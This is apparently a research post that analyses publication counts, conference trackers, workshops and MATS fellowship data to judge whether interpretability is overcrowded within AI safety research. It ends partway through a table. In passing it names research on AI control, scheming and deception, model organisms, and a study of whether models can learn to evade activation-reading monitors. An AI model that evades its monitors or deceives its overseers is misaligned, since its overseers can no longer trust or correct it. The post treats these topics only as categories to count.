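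Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, an index of mostly peer-reviewed research, and found that publications on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. "Mechanistic interpretability" returned 23 publications for 2024, while "explainable artificial intelligence", the broadest term they tried, returned 1,963.

They call one of their problems "broadness". Biologists, physicists and engineers all look for mechanistic explanations, so even the two-word phrase matches work unrelated to understanding neural networks. The problem was worst in PubMed, a medical database, where one match combined machine learning with mechanistic models to study glioblastoma, a brain cancer.

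Their other problem, "exclusion", is missing relevant papers that don't use the phrase. Language researchers, for example, used probing long before anyone called it mechanistic. Researchers in that older tradition complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods under new names. A search for the newer names will therefore find more of the newcomers' work, even where both groups do much the same thing.

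Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone was too broad, while adding "neural networks" excluded too much. They settled on adding "machine learning" instead, and presented results only from Scopus, another large index, because PubMed returned too many results and Web of Science too few.

The LessWrong history includes "probing" in its query, which improves recall but probably lowers precision somewhat. Authors also write about "probing" a model's knowledge of law when they only ask it legal questions. The truthfulness query was even noisier and mostly caught papers about hallucination and factual accuracy. The author flagged this direction as highly noisy and left it out of the total for the field.

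Estimates of the topic's size vary widely depending on which papers are counted. For 2024, the arXiv query returned 257 papers, eleven times as many as Web of Science did for "mechanistic interpretability". *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three venues in 2025, less than a sixth of the arXiv figure for that year. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability research, organises about 13,000 studies by a taxonomy of the field, whereas the arXiv query returned 1,223 papers for 2020–2025 combined.

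The *Mechanist* team selected papers for relevance from a general index of the scientific literature and added some research blogs. It selected them this way partly because closely related mechanisms often have different names, so a word search misses them. But an unconstrained search by similarity of meaning returns papers on the right subject that contain nothing useful about mechanisms. Loose selection is acceptable in a collection built to help a system find ideas, but not in a count meant to show how many people are competing over the same problems.

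The sources do all show the topic growing fast. The Web of Science count rose nearly eightfold, though from a small base, from 3 papers in 2022 to 23 in 2024. The number of papers matching the arXiv query roughly tripled over the same two years. *Topical Phase Transitions* reports 3.7-fold growth and found no similar topic that shrank to offset it.

### Counting steering papers

"Steering" is also an ambiguous search term, since people steer cars, conversations and policy, and steer models with ordinary written prompts. A careful arXiv query would use longer phrases, such as "activation steering", "steering vector", "activation engineering" and "representation engineering", with the same fields and dates as the interpretability query. The results should include the number of papers that matched both queries, since a paper on steering with sparse autoencoders belongs in both counts.

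A looser count exists for conference papers. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, collected abstracts from the main computational linguistics conferences and from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They counted a paper under steering if its abstract contained "steer", under prompting if it contained "prompt", and under fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) if it contained "fine-tune" or "finetune". For NeurIPS the abstract also had to contain "LLM" or "language". Adding the two groups of conferences gives these totals:

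| Year | Steering | Fine-tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 2021 | 4 | 150 | 37 |
| 2022 | 17 | 216 | 266 |
| 2023 | 28 | 345 | 764 |
| 2024 | 71 | 555 | 1,313 |
| 2025 | 188 | 659 | 1,795 |

Growth in 2025 is more informative than the 47-fold rise in steering papers since 2021, which starts from only four papers. Steering papers grew 2.6-fold in 2025, faster than papers on the other common ways of changing a model's behaviour, prompting (1.4-fold) and fine-tuning (1.2-fold). There were still more than nine prompting papers for every steering paper.

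The number of interpretability preprints also grew 2.6-fold in 2025. The match with steering is only limited evidence of a link, because the steering figures come from conferences and the interpretability figures from arXiv, and a paper at a 2025 conference may have gone online in 2024. Still, the two increases could have a common cause, which would not be surprising for topics that use the same models and many of the same tools.

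Searching for the bare string "steer" also matches irrelevant papers. It counts abstracts about steering a chatbot with better instructions, and might count one about steering a self-driving car if it appeared at a language conference. The search also misses papers that describe an intervention on activations without using the word. The count would also rise if casual use of "steerable" grew. Determining how many of the 188 matches concern steering in the strict sense would require a hand-checked sample.

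The figures also don't separate safety research from other work. Ostermann and colleagues are interested in steering because it takes less compute than retraining and is reversible, and their examples include improving a model's performance in other languages and controlling its writing style. Some of the people behind the rise are probably trying to build better products and would not otherwise have worked on alignment. Counting them as part of a crowd in alignment research would overstate how many researchers the rest of the field is losing.

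The dispute over how to classify steering also affects these counts. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is a method of adaptation, like fine-tuning and prompting, and not only an interpretability technique. Another review from the same year, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), lists steering vectors, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders among the methods a paper can study to qualify as mechanistic interpretability. Given the same papers, someone who uses the second review's classification will find a larger increase in interpretability research than someone who uses the first's.

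### How large is the rest of the field?

Researchers differ widely on what they count as AI safety. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) classed 206 of 497 alignment papers as purely technical and the other 291 as sociotechnical, meaning they treat people and institutions as part of the problem. If, for illustration, 60 of the technical papers were about interpretability, they would be 29% of the technical papers but only 12% of all the alignment papers. Most people who complain about crowding have technical research in mind, though they rarely say so.

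Some studies use citations to avoid depending on particular words. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses a map that groups papers by citation, so two groups that cite each other can end up in one cluster even if their vocabularies differ. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET analysts looked for clusters in which a substantial number of publications seemed relevant to safety. Analysts still have to decide which clusters count, and here they chose in advance to look at robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Because the study covered only three areas, interpretability was bound to look like a large part of the field.

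*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a more recent collection, compiled by a former quantitative trader new to the field. It began with about 350 papers from existing lists and Claude's suggestions. The compiler then gathered every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000 in all. Claude read and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it classified with confidence as AI safety papers. Later additions have brought the database to almost 4,000 papers.

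That is about half the size of the LessWrong history's keyword corpus, which has 7,672 safety papers for 2021 to 2025 alone. The interpretability query found 1,189 papers in those five years, equal to 15% of the keyword corpus or about 30% of the Claude-read database. The second figure is too high, because many of the 1,189 would surely fail Claude's test for being about safety and should be removed from the numerator too. Still, someone could double interpretability's apparent share by using a smaller denominator from another study.

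The citation method would also make growth rates calculated from this database too high for almost every topic, with the largest errors for topics whose best-known papers are recent. A paper from 2020 could cite only work that existed by then, so it had fewer chances than a paper from 2025 to cite three of the starting papers. The compiler acknowledges that papers from 2020 and 2021 are especially likely to be missing.

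A count can also select papers by employer instead of subject. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found few or no company papers on multi-agent safety, safety by design, or model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. It also found little reason to expect companies to become much more interested in these areas. These gaps are more relevant to crowding than interpretability's share is, because they suggest where an extra researcher might find fewer others doing the same work.

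### What forum posts add

All of these searches tend to miss work that never becomes a paper, and interpretability has an unusual amount of it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers published most of the early mechanistic work on blogs and forums, including LessWrong, so research databases don't list it. Readers of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* soon pointed out that its database contained nothing from Distill, an online journal that published some of the founding papers on circuits, and was missing two papers from Anthropic's interpretability site. A former member of the Anthropic team added that the site's monthly updates were also valuable.

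Forum posts can record a failed experiment, a small result or an objection to someone's method, often long before a paper appears. But a three-paragraph post and a report of a year's work each count as one, so posts are an even less consistent unit than papers.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, was an early attempt to analyse arXiv papers and forum posts together. They collected 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. They used an algorithm to group the texts by similarity, without choosing topics beforehand. It produced five clusters, which they named agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

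Interpretability did not get its own cluster, but this doesn't mean hardly anyone was working on it, because the number of clusters limits what this kind of algorithm can show. The clustering procedure in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* scores each abstract on every distinctive word or pair of words, ignoring those that occur in only one abstract or in more than 90% of them. It then looks for the topics that best account for the scores, and assigns each paper to its strongest topic. The researcher sets the number of topics in advance, so a modest topic disappears into its neighbours if that number is five and may split into three if it is fifty.

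Kirchner and colleagues found that the mix of posts and papers varied between clusters. Posts outnumbered papers three to one in their collection, so forum users' interests would dominate a merged count. A better method would be to calculate interpretability's share of posts and its share of papers separately, then see whether they move together.

The arXiv counts in *Researching Alignment Research* also fall after 2019, but because of how the team collected papers, not because research declined. The last years of any similar series may mislead in the same way. To find work they had missed, the team trained a classifier on the collection and used a cutoff of 75% for accepting new articles. The paper reports that this found relevant articles. A lower cutoff would have found more, along with more irrelevant ones, so a count that depends on a classifier should include results at two or three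 cutoffs.

The forums' own tags seem to make it easier to count posts by topic, and on LessWrong they reflect some human judgement because both authors and readers can apply them. But a post can carry several tags, so the counts overlap, as they do for the arXiv directions. Enthusiasts may also tag posts on their favourite topic more thoroughly than other people tag theirs. When someone creates a new tag, older posts get it only if somebody goes back to add it, so a sudden rise in posts tagged "activation engineering" could reflect when the tag was created rather than growth in the research.

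Cross-posting also causes double counting. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, so adding the two sites' totals counts the same text twice. Research with both a web version and a preprint, including most of the papers on Anthropic's interpretability site, can also be counted twice. Matching titles removes the obvious duplicates but misses cases where an author changes the title or combines several posts into one paper.

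Setting a minimum karma, the score a post receives from readers' votes, can remove trivial posts. But as readership grows, a post of the same quality tends to collect more votes, so more posts will pass a fixed minimum each year even if authors write no more than before. Taking the top tenth of each year's posts by karma avoids this, but then the number of posts can't show growth in the forum as a whole, only changes in what its readers like. If readers like interpretability, it will make up a larger share of the top tenth than of the forum.

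Kirchner and colleagues' data end in 2022, before the rise in interpretability preprints that the LessWrong history records for 2025, so they can't show whether forum posts rose too. The Alignment Research Dataset would be a natural starting point for an updated count because it includes both posts and papers. However, one of its maintainers, commenting on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, said that the public copy was out of date and that the code did not yet collect comments. The compiler of that post's database had tried to include forum posts from the start but found only a couple, and was working on a better method.

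## What do conference and workshop papers show?

Conferences publish complete lists of the papers they accept, so finding the papers doesn't require a search phrase, but sorting them is harder. A tracker posted on LessWrong in 2026 used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to do the sorting. The model classified all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts.

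The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety (work on frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. It then assigned each of those to one of 17 subdomains and used a 7-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
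|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which meets in December. Even so, ICLR and ICML accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three conferences did in 2025. Safety papers make up a similar share of all three conferences, so adding NeurIPS probably won't change the 8.3% much.

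Safety papers increased 111-fold over the period and accepted papers 4.4-fold, a relative growth of 25. Because the count started at only nine safety papers, we also measured from 2023, when there were 101, and found relative growth of about 5.5. That is still very fast, since the conferences were also growing quickly. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Acceptance rates at the three conferences stayed between about 20% and 30%, so easier admission doesn't explain the rise.

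### Interpretability comes first among 17 subdomains

| Subdomain | Papers | Share | Subdomain | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | Control | 9 | 0.4% |
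| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | | | |

Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers but only 1.2% of all papers the three conferences accepted. The 28% is close to the share in Arb Research's list (26% to 33%) and well above the 15% to 17% in the arXiv searches for 2025. Much of the gap with arXiv is probably due to different denominators, since the tracker puts fairness and truthfulness in separate classes, while the arXiv safety corpus is selected only by matching phrases.

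The HHI is 0.164, which gives an effective number of topics of 6.1 out of 17. The entropy-based number is 8.0. Interpretability contributes almost half of the HHI. But the six largest subdomains have 89% of the papers, and the other eleven share 267. For anyone concerned about neglected topics, those eleven probably matter more than the order of the top six.

Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest subdomain in 2020–2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, even though interpretability's ratio to the arXiv safety corpus fell from 19% to 14% that year. The two findings are compatible because a topic can take the lead while its own share shrinks, if the previous leader's share shrinks more.

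The project's website plots the subdomains by year, and the totals alone put limits on the trend. The conferences accepted 114 safety papers in 2019–2022. At most 61 of them were on interpretability, even if all nine papers from 2019 were, because it came behind adversarial robustness in the next three years. Interpretability took the lead in 2023, and the remaining 596 to 657 interpretability papers make up 27% to 30% of the 2,214 safety papers accepted since then. The share could still have risen or fallen within those four years, and three quarters of all the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

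### Regrouping the subdomains

The ranking depends on how the subdomains are divided. Red-teaming is the search for attacks that work, adversarial robustness is the study of how models withstand them, and safeguards are meant to stop the harm. A researcher who finds jailbreaks can move to blocking them without learning a new field. Counted together, the three have 783 papers, more than interpretability.

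| Grouping | Largest topic | Its share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 subdomains | Interpretability | 28.2% | 0.164 | 6.1 |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming merged | Interpretability | 28.2% | 0.195 | 5.1 |
| Safeguards merged with them too | Attacks and defences | 33.6% | 0.238 | 4.2 |
| Interpretability split into two equal halves | Alignment training | 19.6% | 0.124 | 8.1 |

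Merging only adversarial robustness and red-teaming gives a category of 584 papers, which leaves interpretability in first place with 657. Adding safeguards brings the merged category to 783 and moves interpretability to second. Alignment training could also be merged with scalable oversight, which is about supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check, for a total of 621 papers. The field would then consist of these three blocks and a small remainder, and interpretability would not stand out as the topic that had taken over.

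Other people would use narrower categories. A commenter on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* objected that adversarial robustness was too broad and proposed separating several kinds of jailbreak. By the same reasoning, interpretability could be split into probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits, and the last row of the table shows the effect of splitting it into just two. Interpretability can fairly be called one of the two or three largest areas of safety research at these conferences, but calling it the single largest depends on accepting the tracker's categories.

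Steering is not one of the tracker's 17 subdomains. Steering papers probably fall under interpretability, alignment training or safeguards, depending on how their abstracts present them, so the tracker's totals don't show how fast steering has grown.

### What the classifier could get wrong

The creators published the model's reasoning for every safety paper and revised the prompt until the model's classifications fitted their criteria. Their post gives no error rate against human-labelled papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory built its safety classifier differently, as its *How we define AI safety tools* explains. The team kept only labelling rules with a precision of at least 74% on one set of papers, trained a classifier on the labels those rules produced, and tested it on another set. The 74% threshold is modest, but readers can use it to judge roughly how noisy the rules are.

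Because safety papers are rare, even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly accepted 1% of the other papers, it would add about 535 false safety papers, nearly a quarter of the total. Its false-positive rate for 2019 was at most 0.33%, since it labelled only nine of that year's roughly 2,700 papers as safety. The rate may be higher for recent papers, many of which mention language models, harm or alignment in passing. But even at 1%, false matches would make up only about 110 of the 999 papers labelled as safety in 2026, so they can't account for most of the rise.

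Interpretability's share of safety papers is especially sensitive to how papers are classified, because explainable AI is classed outside safety and no other large subdomain lies so close to that boundary. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) announces a spotlight paper called *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a title that could fit either category. The tracker's creators call the boundary inherently fuzzy. A slightly wider definition of safety that brought in 200 explainability papers would raise interpretability's share from 28% to 34%, while a stricter one that moved 200 out would cut it to 21%.

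Putting papers under the wrong safety topic distorts the counts for small topics more than for large ones. One poster at the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) was about a benchmark for deception probes, and it could count as interpretability, monitoring, or scheming and deception. If one in twenty interpretability papers belonged under monitoring, moving them would shrink interpretability by 5% but grow monitoring by more than 60%. A small topic may therefore look more neglected than it is.

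### Topics that publish elsewhere

The tracker lists nine papers in eight years on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is misaligned and trying to get around its overseers. Some control papers may be classified under monitoring or safeguards, but most of the shortfall is more likely due to control researchers often publishing elsewhere. The same is probably true of model organisms, which has five papers. The tracker's creators warn that much safety work appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, and present their data as a record of how safety is entering mainstream machine learning, not as a census of the field. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on their list.

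This bias doesn't necessarily inflate interpretability's share. The share would fall from 28% to 20% only if we added 957 safety papers from outside the conferences and none of them were on interpretability. But interpretability also has many forum posts and workshop papers that the conferences never accepted. Because of the bias, the nine control papers aren't evidence that hardly anyone works on control. A newcomer choosing between the two topics would learn little from comparing 657 interpretability papers with nine control papers.

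Conferences also favour papers with a clear method, an experiment and a comparison with earlier methods. That suits interpretability better than, say, strategy and forecasting, which has eight papers. The counts therefore partly measure which topics reviewers know how to judge.

### Three workshops on mechanistic interpretability

A workshop is a meeting attached to a conference, usually a day long, with its own organisers and call for papers. In *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, an attendee thought that workshops and side events were better places to find AI safety work than the main programme, and spent all of Sunday at the mechanistic interpretability workshop.

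That was the second workshop in a series. The first was at ICML in Vienna in July 2024, and its page lists 93 accepted papers. The page doesn't give the number of submissions, so an acceptance rate can't be calculated from it. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno mention more than 600 attendees at the second, held at NeurIPS 2025, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third, which ICML 2026 accepted. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate because the first counts papers and the second counts attendees.

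Six hundred people is a lot for a single topic. Tamirisa and Bharathi report in *ML Safety Social* that their meet-ups for all of machine-learning safety drew 150 to 300 people at conferences in 2023 and 2024. The comparison is loose because the social they were planning lasted an hour and a half, while the workshop lasted all day. The workshop also competed with CogInterp, a workshop on interpreting cognition in deep-learning models, which NeurIPS scheduled for the same day and hours.

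Attendance shows how many people are curious about a topic, but many of them may never work on it. Anyone with a workshop ticket for the conference could attend the 2024 workshop. People had an extra reason to be curious in 2025 because, according to *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, the main talks dealt with either the field's difficulties, following Google DeepMind's recent change of direction, or possible ways forward. Some of the 600 attendees may have come for help deciding whether to leave the field.

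### Why submissions are the better count

The number of papers a workshop accepts depends heavily on the space it has. NeurIPS promises each 2026 workshop one room and a designated space with poster boards. Two of the three venues don't allow organisers to tape extra posters to the walls. The Vienna workshop had two one-hour poster sessions, so if each paper was shown in only one, about 47 posters were on display at a time.

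A room with 50 boards and two sessions has space for 100 posters. If 150 papers arrive one year and 300 arrive two years later, the organisers might accept 100 both times. Interest would have doubled, but a chart of accepted papers would be flat. The acceptance rate would fall from 67% to 33%, which someone might mistake for a change in standards. If the conference had assigned a larger room in the later year, acceptances could have doubled with the same 300 submissions.

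The number of available reviewers is the other limit. At three reviews per paper, 300 submissions need 900 reviews, and the people best qualified to write them are mostly busy with their own submissions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked for reviewers in its call for papers, appealing to people who had written a paper on the subject, and the organisers asked again in 2026. NeurIPS had similar trouble when it chose which workshops to host in 2026. It reports inviting 1,021 reviewers and recruiting 353 (NeurIPS, 2026). When reviewers are scarce, organisers have to either assign fewer reviews per paper or screen submissions more strictly before review, and both can change the number of acceptances.

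Submission counts avoid both limits, but they depend on which papers are eligible. In 2024 the workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. Two years later, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited papers already accepted by ICML, along with papers under review at NeurIPS. This change would probably have increased submissions even if researchers had written no more papers. A fair comparison would leave out the 2026 submissions that the 2024 rules would have excluded.

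Growth in a workshop's submissions should also be compared with growth at its host conference. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* lists 9,653 submissions to the main conference that year, while Heidelberg University puts the 2026 figure at 23,918. An ICML workshop would therefore have needed about 2.5 times as many submissions in 2026 as in 2024 to keep pace with the conference. If its submissions had only doubled, they would have fallen by about a fifth relative to the conference's.

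The wider rules also add to the double counting, because an interpretability paper accepted by ICML 2026 may appear in the tracker, on arXiv and at the workshop.

### Can a workshop create papers?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) announced the first workshop and called the event a "lagging indicator" that the topic was gaining legitimacy as an academic field. On that view, researchers were already doing the work before the workshop existed. This must be partly right, since nobody would approve a workshop on a topic that had no speakers or authors.

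But a workshop also gives people a reason to write papers. The 2024 organisers set a deadline, offered $1,750 in prizes and accepted papers as short as four pages. They also invited software, datasets, tutorials, negative results and position pieces. Someone with a month's work on a small model might otherwise have written a forum post or nothing at all. When the same work becomes a workshop paper, perhaps also posted on arXiv, it adds to counts of papers.

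The workshop could have had a large effect on the arXiv series. The interpretability query there found 132 more papers in 2024 than in 2023. If all 93 workshop papers were on arXiv, matched the query and would not have existed without the workshop, they would account for 70% of that increase. The true share must be much lower, because many authors would have posted their papers anyway. One could estimate it by checking how many workshop papers first appeared on arXiv in the weeks around the deadline, and how many of those had an earlier version as a forum post. The second check would help separate new research from research that had only moved from forums to arXiv.

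The year a new workshop starts is therefore a poor baseline. Gaps between meetings, by contrast, can create an apparent decline. The mechanistic interpretability series had no meeting between July 2024 and December 2025, so a count based on it alone would show a collapse in the first half of 2025. Other workshops, including the one on actionable interpretability, accepted similar work during that gap.

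### Other workshops, other topics

BlackboxNLP is an older computational linguistics workshop series on the inner workings of language models. Its 2025 edition accepted 28 full papers, according to BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers*. That is less than a third of the 93 in Vienna, but the Vienna total includes four-page papers, and BlackboxNLP lists other kinds of submission separately. These counts therefore don't show that the newer community is now three times as large as the older one.

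The BlackboxNLP workshop is devoted to interpretability, but its papers also cover other topics. One paper introduces a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and PrivacyScalpel uses probes, a sparse autoencoder and steering to stop models from leaking email addresses, reducing leakage from 5.15% to zero. But others test how well language models reason about obligation and permission, or compare ways of using a language model as a judge, without examining the model's internals. Counting every paper at an interpretability workshop would therefore overstate the amount of interpretability research, as would counting every abstract that contains the word.

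Work on steering is similarly scattered across workshops. The *Call for Papers* for MINT, a 2024 workshop, listed activation engineering alongside model editing and efficient forms of fine-tuning. NeurIPS's list of posters for one of its workshops that year included one on overcoming the limitations of steering vectors and another on fine-tuning a model's internal representations. The page for the Vienna workshop treats steering inconsistently. It cites Turner and colleagues as an example of using mechanistic interpretability to control models, but elsewhere describes representation engineering, a closely related method, as a non-mechanistic alternative that interpretability should outperform.

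One could count the workshops on each safety topic. ICML 2026 accepted 44 workshops. One is on mechanistic interpretability, and another, on compositional learning, has interpretability in its subtitle. Others cover technical AI governance, pluralistic alignment (aligning AI with people whose values differ), the safety and security of agents, and failures of agents. None has control, red-teaming or scalable oversight in its title. NeurIPS 2026 will host 102 workshops. At least four have interpretation or interpretability in their titles, though two of those are about using it for scientific discovery. Other NeurIPS workshops cover language-model security, the reliability of evaluations and the verification of agents.

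The selection process almost guarantees that interpretability appears on these lists as one safety topic among several. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, explain how they chose the 44 workshops from 247 proposals. They shortlisted about 70, grouped similar proposals and compared them within each group. At least 60 of the original proposals, about a quarter, had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and many of these overlapped in scope and invited speakers. The chairs accepted only a handful of them, to leave space for other topics. NeurIPS also tried to balance research areas when it accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals.

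A list of workshops chosen for variety will hide crowding, as Arb Research's curated list tends to. If a dozen groups had proposed workshops on interpretability and only one had proposed a workshop on control, the programme could still have included one of each. The rejected proposals would be much better evidence of how crowded each topic is.

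## What do applications to research programs show?

Workshop organisers seldom publish what they turned down, but some research programmes for newcomers publish figures on the applicants they reject. Those applicants had to choose a topic before writing any papers on it. Most of the figures come from MATS, a fellowship in which new researchers work full time with a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks.

Applications to research programs come well before the papers that result. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* asked people to apply by the end of August 2025 for research running from January to late March 2026. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, so a paper may come out more than a year after its author applied. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in Summer 2025 had done very little mechanistic interpretability before, so a count of papers would have missed them when they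 applied.

People who cite these programmes often mix up four quantities. Applicants' stated interests show what newcomers would like to do, but stating an interest commits them to little, since MATS lets people apply to as many tracks as they wish. The number of mentors reflects what established researchers work on, and the number of places filled reflects what the programme chose to support. Only the number of applicants per place on a topic measures how hard it is to get in.

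Suppose interpretability and AI control each attract 300 applicants to a programme that has 10 places for interpretability and 30 for control. Newcomers are equally interested in both, but interpretability looks neglected if we count places (a third as many as control) and oversubscribed if we count applicants per place (30 compared with 10).

### How MATS cut back on interpretability

In Winter 2023–24, 44% of the fellows' research at MATS was on interpretability, compared with 17% on oversight and control. MATS decided that this was too much interpretability. It had about 60 fellows in a field that it estimated had about 500 technical researchers, and it worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could change the makeup of the whole field. For Summer 2024, it aimed for 35% on interpretability and 27% on oversight and control.

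This went against demand. Interpretability was still the most popular topic among both the 1,331 applicants and the 54 potential mentors in MATS's data on research interests for its next two programmes.

Soon afterwards, a forum reader asked why the summer programme still had so many interpretability mentors. A mentor replied that 11 of the 39 summer mentors (28%) worked on mechanistic interpretability, compared with about 8 of 23 (35%) in the winter. But the count of 11 excluded three people whom MATS had listed under interpretability, because their work did not seem to fit the narrower term. Including them raises the summer share to 14 of 39, or 36%, so the share did not fall unless the winter count also excluded borderline cases.

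The winter figures also differ from each other, at about 35% of mentors and 44% of fellows' research. This is partly because the first figure covers only mechanistic interpretability while the second covers all interpretability, and partly because some mentors take many more fellows than others. Nanda was 4% of the mentors but supervised 16% of the fellows (10 of 63). When the cohort presented its work, 52% of the talks featured interpretability. Figures from the same cohort could therefore be used to argue either that interpretability dominated MATS or that it didn't.

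By Winter 2024–25 the change was large enough to show up whether we count the mentors who applied to MATS, the mentors it accepted or the fellows they supervised. MATS broke down all three groups by research track, and the acceptance rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
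| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 23% |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 31% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 10% |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 13% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 22% |

Interpretability had the most would-be mentors and the lowest acceptance rate. Its share of fellows was about half that of a year earlier, and well below the 35% that MATS had planned for the cohort in between. MATS had begun to support more governance research, which enlarged the total, but excluding governance fellows raises interpretability's share only to 26%. The number of interpretability fellows also fell, from about 28 to 18, even though the cohort was larger.

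The cohort as a whole was slightly less varied than the pool of would-be mentors it came from. By the HHI, the fellows were spread over an effective 4.4 tracks out of five, and the would-be mentors over 4.8. MATS had shifted places from one popular track to another.

MATS describes the rebalancing as deliberate, but expert ratings also influenced it. Twelve advisers rated the mentor applicants out of 10. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and chose among those between 5 and 7 partly to keep the research varied. Six of the advisers worked on interpretability, including Nanda, and six on control or red-teaming, so the panel was unlikely to be hostile to interpretability.

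The published figures don't show whether interpretability mentors got lower ratings than mentors in other tracks. Lower ratings would be some evidence of crowding in the strict sense, because experts would have judged one more interpretability mentor to be worth less than one more control mentor. If the ratings were similar and interpretability mentors were chosen less often from the middle band, that would show only that MATS wanted variety. Ratings by track would still be hard to compare, since most advisers concentrated on applicants from their own area and one area's experts may be more generous than another's.

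### The 2025 and 2026 cohorts

For the next two cohorts, the best evidence is the posters fellows presented at the end. MATS (2025) lists 71 posters from Summer 2025, with 11 (15%) in the interpretability track and 21 in oversight and control. Sixteen of the cohort's 98 fellows wrote those 11 interpretability posters, so the share of people is almost the same. For Winter 2026, MATS (2026) lists 17 interpretability posters out of 54 (31%), making interpretability the largest category again.

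Much of the apparent doubling in interpretability's share between Summer 2025 and Winter 2026 may come from how work was sorted into categories. The Winter 2026 category includes work by several teams on whether overseers can trust a model's written chain of thought. In Summer 2025, most posters on that question were under oversight and control or evaluations. If five of the 17 in the Winter 2026 category were on that question, leaving them out would cut interpretability's share to 22%.

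The Summer 2025 share is probably too low, because three posters in other tracks used or studied interpretability methods. One evaluations poster used probes and activation steering to study a model's concept of itself. Another found a direction in the activations that makes a model disregard a step in its reasoning. A poster in the control track tested whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. Moving these three to interpretability raises its share to 20%. After both corrections, the two cohorts' interpretability shares look similar.

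The track labels are even less useful for identifying steering work. Judging by their abstracts, at least four of the 71 Summer 2025 posters (about 6%) described changing a model's behaviour using a direction in its activations, and two of those four were outside the interpretability track.

In cohorts of this size, a single mentor can noticeably change a topic's share. Nanda supervised four of the 11 interpretability posters in Summer 2025. Without those four, the track would have had seven of 67 posters, or 10%.

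### Applications grew faster than places

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for five cohorts. It is one of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) introduces as background for redesigning its selection process. The analyses are unsigned and published separately from the programme's main website, but MATS presumably produced them itself, because they use anonymised application records that it would hold.

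Their written conclusions sometimes contradict their tables, which deserve more trust, so the figures below come only from the tables. One conclusion is that people with bachelor's degrees make up a growing share of applicants, but the table above it shows a fall from 44% to 35%. Another is that control mentors count mathematical skill strongly against an applicant, but the relevant coefficient is slightly positive.

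The cohort sizes come from other MATS pages, which list about 90 fellows for Summer 2024, 98 for Summer 2025 (*Summer 2025*), and 120 for Summer 2026 (*Summer 2026*).

| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows | Applications per place | Acceptance rate | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
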